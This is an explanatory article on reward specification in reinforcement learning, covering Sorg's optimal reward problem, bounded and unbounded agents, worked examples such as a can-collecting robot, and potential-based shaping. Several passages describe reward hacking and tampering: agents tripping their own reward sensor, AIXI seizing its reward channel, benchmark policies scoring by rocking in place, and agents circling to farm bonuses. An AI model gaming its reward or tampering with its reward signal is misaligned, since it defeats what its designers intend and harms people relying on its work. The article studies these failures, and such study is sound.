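# Does Reward Specification Matter for Agents with Unbounded Capability?

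## Designers, rewards and what it means for an agent to be unbounded

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a designer supplies a rule that scores what happens, and a system looks for behavior that earns a high score. The score is the *reward*, the system is the *agent*, and everything outside the agent is its *environment*. Researchers call the choice of rule *reward specification*. Reward specification requires care in practice because agents find ways to score well that their designers did not foresee.

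Theorists have asked whether the choice of reward still matters when an agent has no limits on what it can compute, know or do. Their answers appear to contradict each other, partly because they use the same words differently. "Reward" can mean the standard by which the designer judges the agent or the number the agent maximizes, and "unbounded" has at least four meanings in the literature.

### A robot that collects cans

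One standard example is small enough to solve by hand. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot knows only whether its battery is high or low, and that is the *state*. At each step it picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, which costs 3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. One possible choice of numbers gives this table:

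| Battery | Action | What happens next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | Stays high or drops to low, with equal chance | 2 |
| High | Wait | Stays high | 1 |
| Low | Search | Stays low or dies, with equal chance; rescuers recharge a dead battery to high | 2 if it lasts, −3 if it dies |
| Low | Wait | Stays low | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | Becomes high | 0 |

The probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the example is a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

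A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here it can be as short as "search when high, wait when low", and there are six rules of that kind. In larger problems a policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and it may give probabilities over actions. To compare policies one needs a *return*, meaning the reward accumulated over time. The most common form shrinks later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

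G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Some theorists instead use the undiscounted sum of rewards or their long-run average. An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every starting state.

Take γ = 0.9 and the policy "search when high, recharge when low", and write v(high) and v(low) for its expected return from each state. A search earns 2 and leaves the battery high or low with equal chance. Recharging earns nothing and leads to a high battery. So

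v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0.9 × v(high)

and the solution is v(high) ≈ 13.8 and v(low) ≈ 12.4. Now try a single departure from the policy. On a low battery, one search would bring the return to 11.3 and one wait to 12.2, both short of 12.4. On a high battery, one wait gives 13.4 against 13.8. No single change helps, and in a Markov decision process that is enough to make the policy optimal.

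### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

In that calculation, the robot tried to maximize the same reward that the designer used to judge it. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis, separates these two uses. The *designer's objective*, R_O, is the reward function by which the designer judges behavior. The *agent reward*, R, is the one the designer builds into the agent, which tries to maximize its return under R. The two can differ, and Sorg's optimal reward problem is to find the R that makes a given agent score best on R_O.

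Chess shows why a designer might want an agent's reward to differ from the designer's own goal, and why someone else might object. The designer wants the program to win, but a reward that comes only at the end of a long game gives it little guidance along the way, so Sorg suggests that an extra reward for taking the opponent's queen might help. Sutton and Barto would reward only the win, since a program that earns reward for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Sorg has in mind a program that cannot easily plan as far ahead as the win, while Sutton and Barto are worried about one that is good at finding ways to earn reward.

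R can also differ from R_O by accident. Sorg imagines a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then discovers that it drives on the shoulder because nobody told it not to. Sorg sets this difficulty aside and assumes designers who understand their own preferences. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead argue that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent works from a *proxy reward*, R̂, which only approximates R_O. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), allows that a designer could in principle write the preferences out in full, but lacks the time and effort to do it.

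### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Many agents choose actions by *planning*. They keep a model of the environment, try out courses of action in it and take the one with the best predicted return. Sorg's planners learn the model by counting. If an action led from one state to another in 3 of 10 tries, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.3. Such an agent is limited by how far ahead it looks. A can robot that looks only one or two steps ahead will wait on a low battery, because waiting brings reward immediately and the reward from recharging comes later. If it looks three steps ahead, it recharges, and looking further changes nothing. An agent has unlimited planning when looking any further ahead would make no difference.

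An agent with unlimited planning may still have a wrong model of its environment. A robot that has searched twice on a low battery, and was lucky not to run out either time, will estimate the chance of running out as zero. With unlimited planning, it will then search every time its battery is low.

A theorist can also ignore how the agent arrives at its actions and allow it any policy. Sorg's unbounded design space contains every mapping from histories (records of past observations and actions) to probabilities over actions, and the designer can choose any of them. For the can robot, the designer need only compare the six short rules and keep the best. An agent built this way need not plan or contain a reward. The designer also does not need to know which environment the agent will face. If there are several candidates, the best mapping is the one with the highest expected score across them,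 and an agent following it may use its first steps to find out which environment it is in.

Marklund and colleagues treat a very capable agent as one that picks its policy with full knowledge of the true environment, including the probability of each outcome under each policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018), an AI alignment research group, describes a similar case, in which an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it and think through every possible course of action. This knowledge covers what will happen but not what the designer wants. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent's only information about what the designer wants is R̂.

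The remaining meaning of "unbounded" concerns power. At the extreme, an agent can affect anything in the world, including its own reward signal. Sutton and Barto define the computation of reward as outside the agent because it sets the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A real robot may not meet that condition. If its can counter is a sensor on a bin, a gripper that can lift a can may also be able to trip the sensor. The table above leaves out this possibility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when agents are physical systems inside their own environment, made of parts that can be modified.

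### Why study an agent nobody can build

Outside toy problems, no physical agent has unlimited planning, a free choice among all policies or full knowledge of its environment. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that every agent built runs on a computer with finite capacity, so it cannot memorize histories of arbitrary length or handle numbers of infinite precision. The paper therefore defines a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on the current state. Many mappings from histories to actions do not fit this definition.

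Even modest problems can require more memory than computers have. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and a table with one byte for each would fill a hundred million one-terabyte disks. According to the physics that Hibbard cites in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, the entire universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits. Time is also limited, because the outside world does not stop while an agent deliberates, as the Alignment Forum's entry *bounded agent* notes.

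No machine can affect everything, but an ordinary one may be able to reach its own sensor and so control its reward signal.

Theorists study unbounded agents even though none could be built. The article *unbounded analysis* names the method, which is to work out what a program would do if it had more computing power than physics allows. The argument for the method uses chess as its example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. But part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess dictates the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal line to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until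 1997, but Shannon understood what kind of work the problem required. Someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with infinite computing power does not yet understand it.

In an essay on its research approach, MIRI applies the same test to goals. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter. Brute force is enough if the task is to get a high score out of an indestructible box. The computer can consider every program up to some complexity as a hypothesis about the box, keep the ones that fit what has happened so far, and take the actions they predict will score best. If the box is destructible, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to open the box and alter it. If the task is to fill the universe with diamond, there is no box to supply a score, so the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. MIRI argued that nobody knew how to write that program,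 however large the computer.

An exact specification also makes its consequences hard to deny. Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a reward maximizer with unlimited computing power, so completely that when critics said it would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could defend it by claiming to have meant a different agent.

Defenders of the method admit that it has weaknesses. Nobody can run the code, so errors take longer to find, and a theorist can simplify away what made the problem hard. Work on reward design risks the second weakness. A theorist who grants the agent unlimited planning but assumes it cannot alter its reward signal has ruled out tampering, and one who gives the agent R_O itself has ruled out misstatement. A theorem about unbounded agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which limits it removes and which it keeps.

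### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, think the limit is the wrong standard for building anything. They define a perfectly rational agent as one with the best of all possible mappings f from what it has perceived to what it does:

f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all mappings f

Here V is the expected score that the mapping earns across a set of environments E. Working out an action takes time, so in any non-trivial environment no program behaves as f_opt would. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximize over the programs l that a particular machine M can run:

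l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over programs l for M

An agent that runs l_opt is *bounded-optimal*. Some program always meets this standard, though another might make better decisions if it had more time. Their running example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If it must route each letter within six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs the procedure of quality 0.5.

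V belongs to the designer. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and note that the agent's program may, but need not, contain an explicit version of it. If the best program for a machine is a reward maximizer, their definition does not specify which reward it maximizes.

### Two questions about the reward

Whether reward specification matters for an unbounded agent is two questions. The first is whether some reward other than R_O can produce better behavior, as measured by R_O. Here the designer knows R_O and could give it to the agent. For example, if the can robot looks one step ahead and has R_O as its reward, it searches until its battery runs low and then waits forever. Its return from a high battery is about 11.8, compared with 13.8 for the optimal policy. The designer wants to know whether a different R could close this gap, and whether a different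 R could help at all if the robot planned without limit.

Suppose the programmer writes a reward that misstates R_O by leaving out the penalty for rescues. The best policy under this faulty reward is to search all the time, even when the battery is low, and a robot with unlimited planning and a correct model will find it. Under R_O, which includes the penalty, that policy is worth only 8.75 from a high battery.

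How bad that is depends on the point of comparison. Theorists mostly compare an agent's performance with the best possible, but Marklund and colleagues object that this cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. They count an agent as harmful if the designer would get more value with no agent. An office with no robot has a return of 0, since there are no collected cans to reward and no rescues to penalize, so the robot with the faulty reward is still better than none. This is not mathematically guaranteed in a larger environment.

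## When an agent should be given a reward that differs from the designer's objective

The can robot that looks one step ahead waits forever once its battery is low, because recharging brings no immediate reward. Suppose the designer gives it a reward R that matches the designer's objective R_O, except that recharging gives a reward of 2. The robot then recharges instead of waiting, and its return under R_O from a high battery rises from 11.8 to 13.8, the maximum for any policy. A robot with unlimited planning already recharges under R_O, so R would not help the designer.

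### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the choice of R into an optimization problem, and Sorg restated it for a designer who is building one agent. Let G(R) be the agent with reward R, and let M be its environment. Running the agent produces a history h of observations and actions. The designer's return on that history, U_O(h), is R_O accumulated over its length. From a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards, the designer wants

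R* = argmax E[U_O(h)], over R in 𝓡, where h comes from running G(R) in M

This formula does not include the agent's own return. An agent may collect a lot of reward under R and still score badly, because R affects the score only through the behavior it produces.

If 𝓡 includes R_O, then R* scores at least as well as R_O, because the designer could have picked R_O. We can't infer from this how much better R* will be or how hard it is to find. The guarantee also holds only for the agent in the formula, so a different agent may need a different reward.

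Singh and colleagues' version averages the score over the environments that the agent might face. Sorg uses a single environment and points out that the two versions are equivalent, since a single environment can begin with a coin toss that determines the rest of it.

### Four agents and a tie

To find out when R* beats R_O, Sorg lets the designer choose everything else about the agent as well: its architecture, its planning depth, its learning rate and so on. In practice these choices must come from a limited set Θ, which contains only agents that the designer can afford to run. The unlimited set Θ̄ contains every possible rule for turning a reward and a history into probabilities over actions. That gives four agents, each of them the best of its kind as measured by R_O:

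| | Best choice from the limited set Θ | Best choice from the unlimited set Θ̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reward is R_O | A | B |
| Designer also chooses the reward | C | D |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, so it cannot lower the best score. Hence A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D. Sorg also claims that C > A in many environments, which is the argument for designing rewards, and that B = D, which means the argument applies only to limited agents.

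Sorg supports the tie only by remarking that B is already optimal for the designer's return. To give the full argument, let V* be the highest expected return under R_O that any mapping from histories to action probabilities achieves.

- The unlimited set includes an agent that, when its reward is R_O, follows a mapping worth V*. B is the best agent with that reward, so B scores V*.
- D also follows some mapping, and no mapping is worth more than V*, so D scores at most V*.
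- The designer could have chosen B when choosing D, so D scores at least as much as B.

Both agents therefore score exactly V*.

Researchers stated the claim more confidently over time, although no one published more of a proof. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) presented it as a conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. The printed conjecture refers to the wrong pair, the bounded and unbounded agents with designed rewards, but the reason given for it fits the two unbounded agents. Sorg's thesis asserted the tie a year later. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) then listed it as a known result, citing the 2010 paper.

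### What the tie leaves open

The proof works, but it would work equally well for the wrong reward. If we replace R_O in the top row of the table with its negative, −R_O, the unlimited set still includes an agent that follows the best mapping for R_O when its reward is −R_O. For the can robot, this could be a program that always searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, whatever reward the designer supplies. The designer would choose that program, and the robot with the reversed reward would also score V*.

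This happens because Θ̄ includes agents that ignore their reward. Sorg treats the requirement that an agent pursue its reward as one of the limits on Θ, so removing every limit also removes this requirement. The tie therefore applies to a designer who can install any behavior and so doesn't need a reward.

A more useful version of the argument concerns agents that do maximize their reward. Suppose an agent knows its environment exactly, accumulates reward in the same way as the designer, and always follows a policy with the highest expected return under its reward R. If R is R_O, the agent earns the highest possible return under R_O, so no other reward could make it do better. The designer of such an agent therefore gains nothing by departing from R_O on purpose, but can still lose by departing from it by mistake. For example, if the can robot's reward omits the penalty for rescues, this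 agent earns 8.75 when 13.8 was possible.

The tie also does not make R_O the only good choice. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies as they were, and potential-based shaping, which the next section explains, supplies a large family of further alternatives. Some optimal rewards look nothing like R_O. For any policy π that picks one action in each state, Sorg defines a reward that pays for obedience to it:

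R_π(s, a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

An agent that maximizes R_π will follow π even if it looks only one step ahead and has a very inaccurate model of its environment. If π is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low", the can-collecting robot that looks one step ahead becomes optimal without any reward for cans.

Sorg uses rewards of this kind to argue that choosing a reward is as general as choosing the agent's program, the choice required by Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality. But to write R_π, the designer must already know the policy, and if the policy depends on a long history, so must the reward. Sorg accepts that a designer could move all of the agent's computation into its reward function. The machine would then have to run the reward function, so its computational limit would still apply.

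All of these results depend on Sorg's assumption that designers know their own preferences and can score behavior by R_O. A designer who uses a mistaken R̂ instead of R_O will find the reward that makes the agent score highest under R̂. None of the theorems above limits how badly that agent might do under R_O.

### Agents with too little foresight or a poor model

The claim is only that C beats A in many environments, so it has to rest on examples. Sorg and colleagues tested it with a simulated bird that hunts worms in a three-by-three grid. Walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. R_O gives a reward of 1 for each worm eaten, and the designer cares about the long-run average of this reward per step.

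In the first experiment, the bird sees where the worm is, learns a model by counting what follows each action, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it must look eight steps ahead to find a plan that earns any reward. If it plans fewer steps ahead, every plan may score zero, and then it moves at random.

The candidate rewards add a payment for variety:

R = β_O × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

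Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. A positive β_c rewards the bird for doing what it has not done recently, so a bird that cannot foresee a worm sweeps the grid instead of wandering. Setting β_O to 1 and β_c to 0 makes the reward equal to R_O. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights using runs of 10,000 steps. They then tested those weights over 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

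At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because a bird that does not plan moves at random under any reward. At intermediate depths the new reward helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the best reward found did as well as, or better than, a bird with R_O that planned two steps deeper. From depth 8 onward the new reward no longer helped, because R_O already produced optimal behavior. These planners discounted later rewards by 0.99 per step, while the designer took a plain average. This mismatch did no harm in such a small grid.

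The next experiment gave the bird unlimited planning and took away part of its sight. It could no longer see the worm unless it was standing on the same square. It still learned and planned as though its current observation told it everything relevant, so it kept no record of which corridors it had already checked. The results were these, with the last column calculated from the one before:

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
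|---|---|---|
| Unlimited planning, reward R_O | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 167 |
| Unlimited planning, best reward found | 0.0745 | about 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 9 |

At the rate in the top row, a bird eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. After it finds food in a corridor, its model predicts food there again, so it keeps trying the same place. A bird that moves at random eats about 700 times as many worms. The best reward found puts a weight of 0.989 on variety and only 0.147 on eating, because the reward for variety has to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. The unbounded agent in the last row plans using its memory of which corridors it has visited since its last meal.

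The bird in the top row plans without limit, so it is unbounded in one of the senses theorists use, but R_O is still close to the worst reward it could have. The benefit of reward design disappears only when the agent has no limit that matters in its environment, and better planning does not remove the limit of a bad model.

Sorg's thesis includes a case in which the best reward sends the agent away from the optimal route. A dark room covers two squares in the middle of the grid, and inside it the bird cannot tell which square it is on. An unbounded agent would probably walk straight through. With R_O, the bird repeatedly enters the room expecting to come out on the other side, but leaves on the side where it entered, and it eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward found penalizes the bird for visiting places that its model predicts badly. With that reward, the bird goes around the room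 and eats 0.0895 worms per step, very near the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoids the room.

The penalty also works in another grid, where a fan blows the bird away from the worm in a way that the bird's model cannot represent. Sorg rounded off the weights from the two searches to get a single reward. With it, the bird earned 0.0896 in the dark-room grid and 0.0801 in the windy one, compared with 0.0335 in the windy grid under R_O. A reward that compensates for a weakness in the agent can be useful in any environment that exposes that weakness.

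Sorg gives both a proof and experimental results for agents with limited computation. An agent that is unsure of its environment but has unlimited computation needs no separate reward for curiosity, because it can work out what it would learn from each action and how useful that knowledge would be later. Real computers cannot do this calculation in general, so Sorg's agent plans as if the average of all the environments it considers possible were the true one. An agent that plans this way has no reason to explore, so Sorg adds a reward bonus proportional to the variance of the agent's beliefs. Sorg proves a bound on how much experience the agent then needs before it performs nearly optimally with high probability.

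Sorg and colleagues built the grids to expose particular weaknesses and chose the reward terms with those weaknesses in mind. The experiments show that large gains are possible, but they give little idea of how large the gain would be for an agent and a task that nobody had matched in this way.

### An agent with too little time

In the foraging grids, the best reward function still rewarded what the designer wanted, with something added, but in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment it contradicted the designer's objective. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. R_O gives 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, so the designer values a fish as much as 25 worms. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm, carry it past barriers without eating it, and use it as bait.

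The agent uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated return from each action in each state and corrects the estimates as rewards arrive. It takes a random action one time in ten to explore. It lives for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, which Sorg varied from 1,000 to 50,000. For each horizon, Sorg searched for the best rewards to give the agent when it had just eaten a fish, a worm, or neither.

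The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. The best reward depends on how much time it will have left:

| Horizon | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 steps | Small reward for worms, none for fish |
| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | High reward for worms, heavy penalty for fish |
| 26,000 steps or more | High reward for fish, heavy penalty for worms |

At middle horizons, the agent could learn to fish but would die before the benefits outweighed the effort. The best reward therefore penalizes eating fish, the food the designer values most. At longer horizons, the best reward penalizes eating worms, which the designer also values, because worms are the bait and an agent that eats them never learns to fish.

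Because the table of estimates starts at zero, adding the same constant to every reward changes how much the agent explores, but not which outcomes the designer prefers. To test R_O fairly, Sorg picked the best constant for it at each horizon. Even so, the agent with R_O fished well enough to make fishing worthwhile only once the horizon reached about 40,000 steps, compared with 26,000 for the agent with the best reward. Beyond 40,000 steps, the agent with the best reward still led by about 450 in total return.

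Changing the agent also changed the best reward. When Sorg made the agent act at random more often, carrying a worm safely became harder, and the best reward switched from worms to fish only at a longer horizon.

A similar dependence appears in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model is not always better for training. If its scores barely vary across the answers that the language model tends to give, training is slow, however accurate the scores are. A reward model that works well for one language model can therefore work badly for another.

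### Counting the cost of finding a better reward

Sorg's comparisons favor reward design in one respect, because they do not count the computation used in the search. Finding the best weights for the bird took a large number of simulated lifetimes, and a designer with that much computing power might have used it to make the bird plan further ahead. Bratman and colleagues separate two claims that earlier work had treated as one. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward makes the agent do better than R_O does, regardless of how much computation it took to find. *Strong mitigation* means that a designer with a fixed amount of computation does better by using part of it to find a reward than by using all of it to maximize R_O.

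To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues built agents in two parts. An inner planner chooses actions to maximize its current reward. An outer learner measures how much R_O those actions earn and adjusts the planner's reward while the agent is running. The two parts share a processor. Bratman and colleagues compared the best two-part agent with the best ordinary planner, considering only agents that can make each decision within τ milliseconds.

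In a small foraging grid, the two-part agent did better when the time budget τ was below about 0.22 milliseconds. Above that, the ordinary planner did better, and it behaved optimally once it could look 11 steps ahead. As with Sorg's tie, the advantage of a different reward disappears as computation becomes plentiful, and searching for one then wastes computation.

The crossing point varied by task. It was about 8 milliseconds in a larger grid, with a planner that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, and about 4 milliseconds in a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. Bratman and colleagues also tried the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions on a full board. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the most demanding setting, but the two-part agent still played better than an ordinary planner given the same time.

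When the agents had to learn their model of the environment, the two-part agent's advantage depended on the task. In the larger foraging grid, it led at every setting, partly because its rewards encouraged exploration that improved the model. In the taxi task, having to learn the model removed the advantage. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the outer learner could not keep up with a planner whose behavior changed as its model did. One outer learner, which had to find a single reward for all situations, did poorly in the taxi task even when the model was correct.

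These budgets are small, and the whole search for a reward counts against one agent's lifetime. A designer who finds a good reward once and uses it in a thousand machines can spread the work of the search across them, so weak mitigation can be enough to justify that work.

### Drives as rewards that evolution selected

Evolution can spread the cost of a search over far more lifetimes than that. In Singh and colleagues' original reading of the problem, the objective is *fitness*, an animal's success in reproducing, and the reward is whatever the animal's nervous system treats as rewarding from birth. If P is the range of environments the animal might be born into and F(h) is the fitness that results from a life h, selection favors

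R* = argmax E[F(h)], over R in 𝓡, where M comes from P and h comes from running G(R) in M

The reading addresses an old question in psychology about why animals do things that bring them no food or comfort. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no prize, and hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because animals that explored left more descendants. An earlier theory held that animals learn to enjoy such activities because they have led to food or comfort in the past, but children start to explore soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection.

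They tested whether a search for fit agents would produce rewards of this kind. A Q-learning agent lives in a grid with two boxes, whose positions differ from one life to the next. A closed box may hold food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime. In one version, the boxes hold no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does during those steps can directly raise its fitness.

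Out of 54,000 candidate rewards, the best one favored opening boxes as well as eating. Young agents with this reward ran back and forth opening the empty boxes, so they knew the route by the time food appeared. They later ate more than agents with the best reward based only on eating. Other candidates made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

Singh and colleagues report an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an animal with a complete understanding of cause and effect would do best if it cared only about its expected number of descendants. Any weight on food or sex would make it do strictly worse. Animals lack that understanding, so they do better if they desire food and sex for their own sake. Sorg takes another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the fear of snakes. Many people stay afraid of a snake after someone tells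 them it is harmless. This fear is useful because people are not good at telling one kind of snake from another, and finding out by experience could kill them.

Samuelson and Swinkels's fully informed animal is equivalent to Sorg's agent B, with fitness in place of R_O. The tie in Sorg's table shows only that no departure from the objective helps an unbounded agent. Samuelson and Swinkels's conclusion is stronger because it implies that some departures make such an agent do worse.

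The analogy between evolution and a designer breaks down because a designer must supply the objective, R_O, or at least be able to recognize good behavior, before any search can begin. Natural selection works without a description of fitness, since animals either leave descendants or do not.

### Searches that reward designers run today

Another difficulty for both evolution and the designer is that a search can test a reward only in the environments it includes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, examined what happens outside them. The agents learned to solve small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Besides the reward for solving a puzzle, they had four artificial drives: to see something new, to pick things up, to put them down, and to open or close things. Twelve numbers set how strong each drive was, how far an event satisfied it and how fast it returned. Metoyer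 searched for good values of these numbers in 1,560 training runs on two puzzles.

On a third puzzle that the search had not used, the winning drives raised the average success rate during training from 0.004 to 0.457. A hand-made reward that identified the right key and the right door raised it to 0.768. Metoyer then went back to one of the original puzzles and added an action that satisfied every drive at once without effort. The success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no drives. The search had never included such an action, so it could not favor drives that would withstand one.

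That failure was partly due to limited learning. In an earlier study with a hand-designed reward and a similar shortcut, Metoyer's agents also stopped solving the puzzle, even though solving it was still the optimal policy under their reward.

Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward by trying every candidate in turn. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that exhaustive search does not scale, and instead adjusts the reward gradually while the agent learns. More recently, researchers have used language models for the search. The model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent under each one and scores the results, and the model revises its code based on the scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) implements 14 published methods in a common framework, from Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search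 to recent methods that use language models. It traces this work back to the optimal reward problem, with a benchmark score replacing the designer's return.

That substitution matters because an agent can earn a high reward without behaving as intended. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had done its task as they would expect. On tasks with simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote controllers by hand that scored about as well by hopping backward or rocking in place. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

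The study had only two raters, but the difference between rocking in place and walking is clear enough without a larger sample. The searches had found rewards that made their agents score well on the benchmark, but that score was itself a proxy for what the benchmark's designers wanted, and a better search for R* could not correct it.

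## Rewards that help a limited agent and mislead an unbounded one

A designer who fits a reward to a limited agent may later use the same reward for a more capable one, because hardware gets faster and models improve with data. A reward that helps a short-sighted planner can make a far-sighted one perform worse than the short-sighted planner did under the designer's own objective, R_O.

### A bonus that fails when the agent looks further ahead

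An agent starts in state S, where it can take a reward of 1 and stop, or move to A. From A it can move to B or return to S. At B it collects a reward of 10 and stops. R_O contains only these two rewards, and the discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that plans one step ahead compares a reward of 1 for stopping with 0 for moving to A, so it stops. The designer would prefer that it collect the 10, which is worth 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8 from S. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 for entering A and 3 for entering B. The agent then moves to A, because 2 is more than the 1 for stopping, and on to B, because 3 is more than the 0 for going back, and it collects the 10.

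An agent with unlimited planning has another option under this reward. The direct route earns

2 + 0.99 × 3 + 0.99² × 10 ≈ 14.8

but an agent that goes back and forth between S and A collects the bonus of 2 on every other step:

2 + 0.99² × 2 + 0.99⁴ × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 100.5

So it circles forever. It never takes the 1 or the 10, and the designer gets 0.

The agent does not need anything close to unlimited planning for this to happen. Suppose it makes a new plan at every step, always looking the same number of steps ahead:

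| Steps ahead | Behavior under R_O | Designer's return | Behavior with bonuses | Designer's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Takes the 1 | 1 | Collects the 10 | 9.8 |
| 3 | Collects the 10 | 9.8 | Collects the 10 | 9.8 |
| 4 or more | Collects the 10 | 9.8 | Circles forever | 0 |

With a planning depth of four, an agent in A can finish at once for a return of 3 + 0.99 × 10 = 12.9, or go back to S and then finish for a return of 0.99 × 14.8 ≈ 14.6. It goes back to S, and because it faces the same comparison each time it reaches A, it keeps planning to collect the reward of 10 and never does. The agent must also be patient for this to happen, since with a discount factor below about 0.92, even an unlimited planner goes straight to the reward of 10.

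Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for heading toward the goal. Sorg recounts that the agent rode in circles until they also punished it for heading away from it.

### Charging for the way back

The loop is profitable because the agent earns 2 for entering A and pays nothing when it leaves. *Potential-based shaping* makes it pay. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to R_O whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

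F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 5, with a potential of 0 once the agent has stopped. The rewards become:

| Move | R_O | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S to A | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| A to S | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| A to B | 0 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Collect the 10 and stop | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The one-step planner still chooses A over the reward of 1, and B over S. One trip around the loop now earns 1.98 + 0.99 × (−2) = 0, while the direct route earns 1.98 + 0.99 × 2.95 + 0.99² × 5 ≈ 9.8, which is also its value to the designer. Agents of every planning depth now collect the reward of 10.

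Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policies of a Markov decision process. The main step is to add up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded and γ is less than 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so a policy that was optimal under R_O is still optimal.

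The sum also shows why the potential must be 0 after the agent stops. If taking the reward of 1 led to a final state with a potential of 10, the agent would earn 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and no later move would cancel the extra 9.9.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change without this form may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Bonuses without this form can still be harmless in a particular case. If the bonus for entering B is 100 instead of 3, the direct route earns 110.8 and the agent stops circling. But if γ then rises to 0.999, the loop is worth about 1,000 and the agent circles again.

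### Shaping as a first guess

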